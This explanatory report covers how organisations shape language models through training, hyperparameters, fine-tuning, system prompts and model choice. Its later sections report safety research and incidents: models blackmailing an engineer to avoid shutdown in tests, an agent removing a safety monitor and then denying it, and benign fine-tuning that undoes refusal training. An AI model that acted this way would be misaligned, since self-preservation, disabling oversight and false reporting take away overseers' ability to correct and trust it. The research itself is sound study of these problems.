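# How training, hyperparameter tuning, fine-tuning, system prompts and model selection give organisations control over language models

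## What can be changed in a language model, and by whom

A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating, from the text so far, how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants and many customer-service tools run on language models. Many organisations that sell these products did not build the model inside them, but they can still shape what it does. Organisations have five main ways to control a model's behaviour: training a model, setting the hyperparameters of that training, fine-tuning an existing model, writing the system prompt, and choosing which model to run. When a product gives a customer dangerous advice, who is responsible depends partly on who could have used any of these methods.

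The five act on different parts of the machinery, so it helps to see the machinery first.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores into next-token probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three words. Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

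The model's output is the whole set of probabilities for the next word, and picking a word from it is a separate step. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word". Aboulalaâ compares picking a word to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per word, each with a length proportional to its word's probability. The piece for "cat" is the longest, but about a third of the darts land elsewhere. The chosen word is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one.

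Decoding settings control this draw. The best known is temperature, a number that divides every score before the scores are converted to probabilities. With no change to the model itself, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50.

The scores themselves come from the model's parameters, also known as weights: the numbers inside the model that turn an input into an output. Large models have between a billion and a trillion of them, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Call the full set θ. Call the system prompt s (the instructions that a developer or deployer places before the conversation), the user's message x, and the reply y. The model then amounts to one expression:

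p_θ(y | s, x)

In words, this is the probability of reply y, given system prompt s and user message x, for a model with parameters θ. Because the reply grows one token at a time, the expression is a product of single steps:

p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, x) × p_θ(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

### Where the five activities act

Training is the search for θ. The basic step, as Aboulalaâ sets it out, takes a small batch of text, measures how badly the current parameters predict it, works out in which direction the error grows fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

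new θ = old θ − η × gradient

The gradient is that direction of fastest growth, and the data enters the model through it. The symbol η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. It is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that people or a search procedure choose and that the model does not learn from data. Other hyperparameters settle how the model is built, and so how many parameters there are to train. None of them appears in p_θ(y | s, x). Once training stops, the learning rate has done its work, and its only trace is the θ that the training reached. (Engineers often call temperature a hyperparameter too. It is better to keep it apart as a decoding setting, because it acts on a finished model.)

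Fine-tuning applies the same kind of update as training to a model that already works, usually with much less data, and turns its parameters θ into a nearby θ′. Writing a system prompt changes s but not θ. Model selection replaces one θ with another without altering either.

Only training and fine-tuning modify parameters, so "parameter modification" is a loose label for the group. Hyperparameters control how training arrives at the parameters, while system prompts and model selection leave them unchanged. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM Research, makes the same distinction. It sorts methods by where they act: on the input, on the model's weights or architecture, on its internal state during a calculation, or on the sampling of its output. Prompting falls in the first class and fine-tuning in the second. The scheme leaves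 out model selection because the toolkit takes a base model as given.

The loose label can mislead because changing the parameters is not the same as changing the behaviour. Aboulalaâ points out that two different sets of parameters can define the same probabilities, so nobody could distinguish the two models by their replies. And adding one sentence to s can alter every reply a product gives without changing θ.

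The expression also shows how much the system prompt depends on training. Both s and x stand to the right of the bar, as text for the model to continue, and the formula doesn't rank them. The developer sets the ranking. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the order OpenAI published for its chat models, in which OpenAI's own messages take precedence, then those of the company building on the model, then the user's. A model follows that order only so far as its developer has trained it to, so a company writing a system prompt relies on a θ that it usually did not make.

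### The model and the system around it

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of copyright in generative AI, describes a model by itself, which is a set of parameters on a disk, as "an inert artifact" that only experts with substantial computing power can use. Everyone else needs someone to embed it in software, and the result is an AI system. The difference matters because people tend to call both "the model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

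Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary between AI models and AI systems. They propose that, for present-day AI, a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under these definitions, the model includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that some fine-tuning methods attach to an otherwise frozen model. The system prompt, the temperature and any database the product uses are part of the system but not the model.

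Companies use the word "model" less strictly. As Sun and colleagues note, OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering. Sheh and Geappen (2025) deliberately accept the wider usage in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*. An outsider often cannot tell whether a vendor's "model" is a single trained network or a bundle that includes hand-written rules, so they count everything its creator ships as one self-contained unit as part of the model. This is sensible for a buyer listing suppliers, but the narrow definition is more useful for working out what somebody changed, because it keeps θ separate from everything else. Both definitions leave the system prompt outside the model.

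The five activities leave out several other means of control. A system can retrieve documents, from the web or a company's own files, and add them to the text that the model continues, so that the output is conditioned on them as well as on s and x. A filter can block a message before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. A company that wants its assistant never to quote a price may have more success with a filter that catches currency signs than with any amount of fine-tuning. Tool permissions determine what actions a reply can trigger, such as sending an email or opening a patient's record. Decoding settings change how the output is drawn from the model's probabilities, and activation steering alters intermediate values in the model's calculation without changing its parameters.

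### Who can change what

The organisations involved form a supply chain. The developer trains the model and makes it available. A host runs the model on its own computers and lets other software send requests to it. An integrator sets up the model inside a product, a deployer puts that product to use, and a user types the messages. Statutes divide the chain differently, using terms such as "provider" that carry legal duties.

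According to Sheh and Geappen, whoever runs the training program controls the hyperparameters, and the integrator often controls the system prompt. They add that the application's programmers, the integrator and even the user, through a menu, may each have a say in which model is used. Lee and colleagues note that a different organisation from the one that did the original training can fine-tune the model.

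Sheh and Geappen give the example of a hospital negotiating a contract for a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital is the deployer, and it deals mainly with the integrator that configures the system. The integrator relies in turn on the developers of at least two models, a specialised medical one and a general one. When the medical model is unavailable, the software may switch to the general one, so model selection happens during use without the doctors knowing. Sheh and Geappen suggest that the hospital forbid silent switching and require the chatbot to show when it is running without the medical model. A contract clause can govern the product's behaviour in this way only if the hospital has found out that the chatbot uses more than one model.

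One organisation can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Several organisations can also contribute to one product, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a product with at least four contributors. The companies that face the public "heavily influence how models are presented, interpreted, and used" (*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025), but they depend on model providers that their customers never see.

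According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how others will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know about the failures. The party best able to foresee a particular harm may therefore not be able to change θ or s.

### Six measures of control

An organisation can change something about a language model and still not get the behaviour it wants. How much control an activity gives depends on six things, which the table illustrates with a furniture shop that runs a chat assistant for its customers.

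| Measure | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which behaviours can the activity change? | The shop can tell the assistant to answer in Welsh, but the instruction achieves little if the model learned hardly any Welsh. |
| Reliability | How often does the change hold? | The shop asks for replies under 100 words and gets them in 95 chats out of 100. |
| Persistence | Does the change survive what users type? | A customer pleads for twenty messages, and the assistant still does not promise a refund. |
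| Precision | Does everything else stay as it was? | Replies become shorter without losing the warning to fix the bookcase to the wall. |
| Reversibility | How easily and completely can the organisation undo the change? | The shop deletes a line about a sale, and the assistant stops mentioning the sale. |
| Visibility | Can others find out what changed? | The shop swaps models overnight, and customers have no way of knowing. |

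Checking only whether a model made the requested change can confuse reliability with precision, because it misses any unwanted changes made along the way. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They scored texts on four scales (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) and asked models to change each text by a stated amount on some of them. Error along the requested direction means that the model did too much or too little. Movement in any other direction is a side effect, such as when a user asks for a text that is harder to read and the model also makes it more formal. They also sampled goals evenly, so that rare requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones, which makes the test relevant to reach as well.

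Over 2,048 such requests, the median error of the first kind fell from 0.667 of the requested change with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to 0.455 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Even for the best Llama model in the test, a median of 0.718 of the total movement was unrequested, and variations in the prompt, including telling the model to change nothing else, did not solve the problem. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, though the distinction between the two kinds of error does not depend on the figures.

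Strengthening an intended change can also increase its side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of making two small Google models express a chosen concept, including prompting, fine-tuning and many forms of activation steering. When they increased a method's strength, the concept generally appeared more clearly, but the side effects also grew. No form of activation steering outperformed their better prompting method at expressing the concept without causing more side effects.

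The effect of instructions or steering can weaken during a conversation even when nobody attacks the system. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the opening instructions have less influence as the conversation gets longer. *DIAL* (2026) proposes a steering method that acts on every token of a reply, and reports that its effect also weakened over ten turns. A shop that tests its assistant only with single questions will not see this.

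Visibility differs from the other five because it concerns people who do not hold the controls. The developer's layer of a system prompt can conflict with the deployer's, and *Position is Power* counts this layering as a problem for transparency and accountability. Even controls that companies offer openly can be obscure. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, finds that preset modes with names like "research" or "creative" give little advance information about what they change in the model's behaviour, or how.

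## Training a model from the start

A developer that trains a model from the start begins with random parameters, so the model first produces gibberish. The developer changes the parameters in two phases. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, first with examples of good answers and then with rewards. In both phases the developer chooses data or a way of scoring replies, then has to test the model to find out what behaviour resulted.

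### Pre-training: the choice of text

During pre-training, the training program compares the model's next-token probabilities with real text and measures the error with a formula called the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × [log p_θ(w₁) + log p_θ(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p_θ(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)]

Here w₁ to w_T are the tokens of the text, T is the number of tokens, and θ is again the parameters. Each term p_θ(…) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text, and log is the natural logarithm. In the earlier example, the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.659 after "The dog chased". If the text continues with "cat", the loss for that token is 0.42. If it continues with "car", which had a probability of 0.099, the loss is 2.31. Training reduces the average of these losses.

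The loss formula doesn't measure whether text is true, polite or lawful. If the training data repeats a falsehood often enough, the loss falls as the model learns to repeat it. The developer exercises control by choosing which websites, books and code to include, in which languages and proportions, and what to leave out.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what a developer can achieve by leaving text out of the training data. They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the parts most useful for biological weapons. They measured the dangerous knowledge indirectly, using public exam questions on related but harmless knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, one of them on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed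 every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

The filtered models lost much of the targeted knowledge, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They did no better than chance on a form of the exam that required rating each answer without seeing the others. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier safeguards. Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard, scrambles how a finished model internally processes harmful material. It quickly stopped working when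 the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous topics well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A deployer that connects such a model to a search engine could therefore unintentionally restore some of the information the developer removed. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt.

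Leaving text out of the training data controls a model's conduct less well than its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI systems behaving badly, in science fiction and in AI safety research. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each version 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning against what the AI's developers or users intend. In one scenario, an AI designing its own successor can either make the successor follow the official specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators.

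The team had other models write thousands of documents about AIs in situations similar to those in the questions based on articles. The models wrote none for the questions based on textbooks, so those questions can be used to test whether an effect spreads to unfamiliar scenarios.

| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
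| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added (about 1% of the text) | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added (about 1% of the text) | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions matters most, because the model had not been trained on any documents written for those scenarios. The documents about misbehaving AI worsened the model's conduct only in the scenarios they described. Improving the model's conduct also slightly lowered its average scores on seven tests of ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

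The models were small and answered two-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure how much the results vary by chance. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does with real tools over a long task. Still, the comparison is unusually clear, because the developer changed only about one document in a hundred and the model's choices changed a great deal.

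Pre-training also affects how well some later controls work. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) took copies of a model called CrystalCoder at intervals during its training and lightly trained each one to hold a conversation. They then tried to make each copy sound angry by activation steering, which alters intermediate values in the model's calculation. This had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it began to work quite suddenly. Yet earlier copies could already express anger when a prompt called for it. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also responded more weakly. The finding applies only to activation steering and doesn't show when a model starts to obey a system prompt. But it means a developer can end up with a model that has a concept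 but doesn't respond to one of the tools for controlling it.

### Post-training: examples, then rewards

A pre-trained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The developer therefore trains it on conversations in which an assistant answers well. Researchers call this stage supervised fine-tuning, although here it is part of the developer's original training, not a later adaptation by somebody else. The loss is the same as before, except that it is normally calculated only on the tokens of the assistant's reply.

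The developer decides who writes the example replies and what a good one looks like, including how long and blunt it should be and how readily the model should refuse requests. The model learns habits as well as facts from these examples. This stage uses comparatively little text. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens over two passes, after earlier training on 550 billion tokens.

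Training on example answers requires somebody to write each one, and it's often easier to judge an answer than to write one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a scoring method rates them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more probable. To produce the scores, the developer can have people compare pairs of replies, then train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which reply they would choose. An AI model can make the comparisons instead of people, using written principles. For mathematics or code, a program can check whether the answer is right.

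Developers commonly state the objective as a reward minus a penalty. Training searches for the θ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β × D(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

- x is a user's message from a set that the developer has chosen, and y is a reply that the model being trained produces.
- r(x, y) is the reward, a single number that says how good the reply is.
- E[…] is the average over many messages and replies.
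- p_θ is the model being trained, and p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage began.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's replies have moved from the old one's. It is the average of log p_θ(y | s, x) − log p_ref(y | s, x), where s is the system prompt, and it equals zero when the two models give every reply the same probability.
- β is a positive number that sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

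The penalty is there because r only approximates what the developer wants. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange replies that happen to score well.

The objective also shows why the starting model matters. Its exact solution gives each reply a probability proportional to p_ref(y | s, x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a question it can't answer correctly: "I don't know", with a reward of 1, and a made-up answer, with a reward of 0. If β is 1 and the starting model replies "I don't know" half the time, the exact solution does so 73% of the time. If the starting model does so only 1% of the time, the same reward raises this to 2.7%. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, but the example shows how rewards amplify what a model already does.

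Tice and colleagues tested whether the effects of their pre-training text survived this phase. They trained all four models on the same supervised examples, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies using direct preference optimisation, which has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. Under a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained on unaltered text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pre-trained with text about well-behaved AI.

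The documents can be added late in training. In a separate comparison, finished models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the documents were added throughout training, and 15.2% of the time when they were added only in the last 1% of training before post-training. A developer can therefore apply the method to a model it already has without repeating all of pre-training.

Other results were harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on unaltered text. The well-behaved model became slightly worse during post-training, perhaps because its safety examples concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception and power-seeking. Leading developers also post-train their models for much longer, with kinds of reinforcement learning that the study left out, so pre-training could influence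 their models less.

### From a written statement to training data

Someone has to decide which replies deserve a high reward. Two leading developers publish long statements of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers its Claude models, and OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models behind ChatGPT.

Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for the model to learn from. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce training material: texts that help a model understand it, conversations where it is relevant, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. A developer can train a model on the texts with the same next-token loss as pre-training data, use the replies as supervised examples, and use the rankings to shape the reward.

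OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it describes the desired behaviour and not the training method. One such method is deliberative alignment. A model answers difficult requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, and another model grades the answers against those rules. OpenAI then trains on the best answers with the rules removed from the prompt, and also uses the grading model to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. In the notation used earlier, this moves an instruction from s into θ, so the model should behave as if the rules were in its prompt even when they aren't.

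*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does something similar, and what worked. The work began because Claude 4 models, in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had not trained them to do this. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how AIs in stories behave. In one of the tests, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

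The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant passed up the chance to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the tests. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then produced new replies with an added system prompt that encouraged the model to think about its ethics, and removed that prompt before training. These replies also gave reasons for the good conduct, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

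A third set of examples contained no such scenarios. Instead, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The team split the constitution into parts, and for each part Claude wrote a difficult request, improved it and drafted a reply. Claude then rewrote the reply using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this final rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 times higher.

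Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This agrees with what Tice and colleagues found on much smaller models. However, Kutasov and colleagues worked on their own company's models and warn that other developers may get different results.

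### Where the aim and the behaviour part

The developer controls behaviour only indirectly, by choosing the data and rewards that the training program fits the model's parameters to. Training can teach a model things as broad as a language, a profession's knowledge or a whole manner of conduct. This control is not very precise, because training on the same data and rewards could produce any of many different models.

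The rewards can be wrong. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to pick good examples, the result was even worse than the modest improvement from 22% to 15%. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging right conduct in those situations. A flawed reward can also make a model worse for all its users at once, as when an April 2025 update caused ChatGPT to flatter them.

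A model trained on scenarios like those in a safety test can score well on that test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near-copies of the blackmail scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, although the two would have seemed about equally safe to a developer who looked only at the blackmail test.

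OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version of the document, which OpenAI usually writes for a point up to three months ahead. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. No training can cover every situation. And a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Another round of training can fix the lag, but the other three problems are inherent to training.

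The way a developer writes its aims may add to the trouble. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the new examples teach this judgement, because in many of them several considerations point to the same answer. Such examples can't show which value should take priority when two conflict, which is when a model most needs guidance. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI still relies on rules of action where Anthropic emphasises character. The results from Kutasov and colleagues give some support to explaining reasons, but none of these studies compared the two companies'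 documents directly.

Both companies concede the gap. OpenAI said with its October update that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that it was testing new training methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it conflicts with the Spec, which lists honesty as a core value.

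OpenAI replies that the Spec is a target, and that it treats training that teaches the opposite as a serious bug. Its newer models also do better than its older ones on a set of tests it has published based on the Spec, though OpenAI acknowledges that a little of this improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original test scenarios. But Kutasov and colleagues say their checks cannot rule out situations in which the model would take harmful action on its own.

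### What training costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula for the price of the computing in a training run:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Dividing that number by a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and by its utilisation (the share of that speed it achieves in practice), gives the training time in seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to hours. At 30% utilisation, a single chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 21,000 hours, close to the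 20,000 that Tice and colleagues report for each of their models. At the $1.50 to $3 per hour that Denain and Wu assume, training would cost roughly $30,000 to $60,000.

A leading model costs thousands of times more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts data from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates have wide margins of error and cover only some models.

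The final run is also a small part of the expense. Before it, a developer pays for experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, or around $30 million each for final runs over a year. A company can therefore train its own models from the start for far less than OpenAI spends, particularly if it learns from the leaders' experiments and accepts being somewhat behind them.

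Staying in the lead costs much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That figure covers both training and other uses, such as serving customers. Salaries add to the expense. A 2024 Epoch AI study of training costs found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model. The same study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, making them too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations. Most hospitals, banks and shops that use language models will never make the decisions about data and reward that shaped those models.

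## Setting hyperparameters

Besides choosing data and rewards, a developer has to set hyperparameters, such as how many parameters the model has. The University of Cambridge's *Training ML Models*, a guide for researchers, gives as examples the number of layers in a network, the number of passes over the training data, and the learning rate, which controls how large each training step is. The number of layers is an architectural setting, while the other two govern training. Temperature, which engineers often add to such lists, is a decoding setting.

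Architectural settings fix the model's structure. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and the length of that list is the model's width. By a common rule of thumb, the number of parameters is about 12 × layers × width². GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the rule gives 174 billion parameters, which is very close to its actual size. A developer that later wants a different width generally has to train a new model.

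Training-time settings include the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples are used for each update), the number of passes over the data, and β, the weight on the post-training penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. When an organisation fine-tunes with an adapter, it also chooses the adapter's rank, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make. Bigger batches let more chips work at once, but *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) cites experiments from 2017 in which networks trained with large batches did worse on new data.

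Decoding settings, such as temperature, top-p and reasoning effort, apply to a finished model, and a customer can change them for each request.

### How developers find good settings

To tune a hyperparameter, a developer trains a model with each of several values, scores the models on held-out data (examples kept out of training) and keeps the value that scores best. The Cambridge guide advises using one held-out set for this and saving another for the final test. Otherwise the developer would choose settings that happen to suit the final test, and the score would overstate the model's performance.

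Grid search tries every combination of the chosen values, so five values for each of three settings require 125 training runs. Random search picks combinations at random, which is often more efficient because usually only one or two settings matter much. In nine runs, a three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, while random search tests nine. Bayesian search uses the results so far to predict how untried combinations would score, then chooses the next one based on the predicted scores and their uncertainty.

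Whichever method a company uses, it gets the settings that score best on the measure it chose. If it fine-tunes a model to sort invoices and measures only accuracy, the search won't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

Full searches are too expensive for large models. By the earlier estimate, training one 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $30,000 to $60,000, so a grid of 125 runs would cost about $4 million to $7.5 million. Training a leading model costs thousands of times more than training one of this size. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, calls traditional search infeasible for this reason. Developers instead tune small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

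One way to extrapolate is to fit a power law. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.004 for a model with 10 million parameters and 0.002 for one with 100 million. If every tenfold increase in size halves the best rate, the best rate for a model with 10 billion parameters is 0.0005. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) describes versions of this method based on model size, loss or training compute, and later versions based on both model size and the amount of data.

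Another way is to keep the best learning rate the same as models get wider. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, does this by adjusting the starting parameters and the size of the updates according to the model's width. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* cites a test in which researchers found settings on a model with about 40 million parameters and used them on one with 6.7 billion, for about 7% extra compute.

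Scaling laws can fail far outside the range of sizes used to fit them, and μP doesn't directly cover an increase in the amount of training data. The best learning rate can also shift as a model gets deeper. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proposes a correction that lets developers reuse the result of one small search at every size it tested. Without the correction, the same training method was briefly competitive at medium scale, but at large scale its compute efficiency fell to 0.70 times that of the baseline.

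All these methods look for the settings that give the lowest loss, so a developer can use them to choose an excellent learning rate without knowing how the model will respond to a harmful request.

### Two settings in numbers

In the exact solution of the post-training objective, each reply's probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(reward/β). Suppose a user sends an assistant a blurred photo of a medicine label and asks for the dose. The starting model guesses with probability 0.9 and asks for a clearer photo with probability 0.1. The developer gives guessing a reward of 0 and asking for a clearer photo a reward of 1.

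- With β = 1, the guess gets 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the request gets 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27. The request's new probability is 0.27 ÷ (0.9 + 0.27), or about 0.23.
- With β = 0.25, the guess still gets 0.9, but the request gets 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46. Its new probability is 5.46 ÷ (0.9 + 5.46), or about 0.86.

The same reward therefore produces an assistant that usually guesses or one that usually asks, depending on β. The reward determines which reply training makes more likely, and β affects by how much. If the developer rewards the guess instead, the probability of asking for a clearer photo falls to about 4% with β = 1 and to 0.2% with β = 0.25. If both replies earn the same reward, their probabilities stay at 90% and 10% whatever β is.

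Temperature has a similar effect on the choice of the next word. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, the top word's probability rises to 0.87 and the last word's falls to 0.02. At 2, the top word's probability falls to 0.51 and the last word's rises to 0.19. The ranking stays the same at every temperature, so if the most probable word is wrong, a low temperature makes the mistake more frequent.

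Top-p excludes the least likely words. The program selects words from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least p, then draws only from those. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it keeps the first two words, whose probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and drops the third.

### Learning rate and safety

When a company fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data, the model can start answering some harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. How often this happens depends partly on the hyperparameters. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested this by training Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 judged the model's replies to harmful requests. It rated 0.3% of them highly harmful before the fine-tuning, and the table shows the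 share afterwards.

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harmful share at every batch size. Smaller batches also increased it, possibly because they mean more updates. One pass through the data in batches of 16 takes eight times as many updates as one in batches of 128.

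Extra passes over the data made little difference. The share for the Llama model was 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass, then fell to 23.0% after five.

These models are now very old, but newer small models show a similar pattern. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on harmless data in different languages. Training for three passes over the data instead of one seldom made much difference to how often the models complied with harmful requests in English. For some models, a small amount of fine-tuning had already undone most of the safety training. When tested in the language used for fine-tuning, some models complied less after more passes,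 perhaps because the longer training had made them less capable. A lower harm score can therefore mean that a model has got worse at answering any request.

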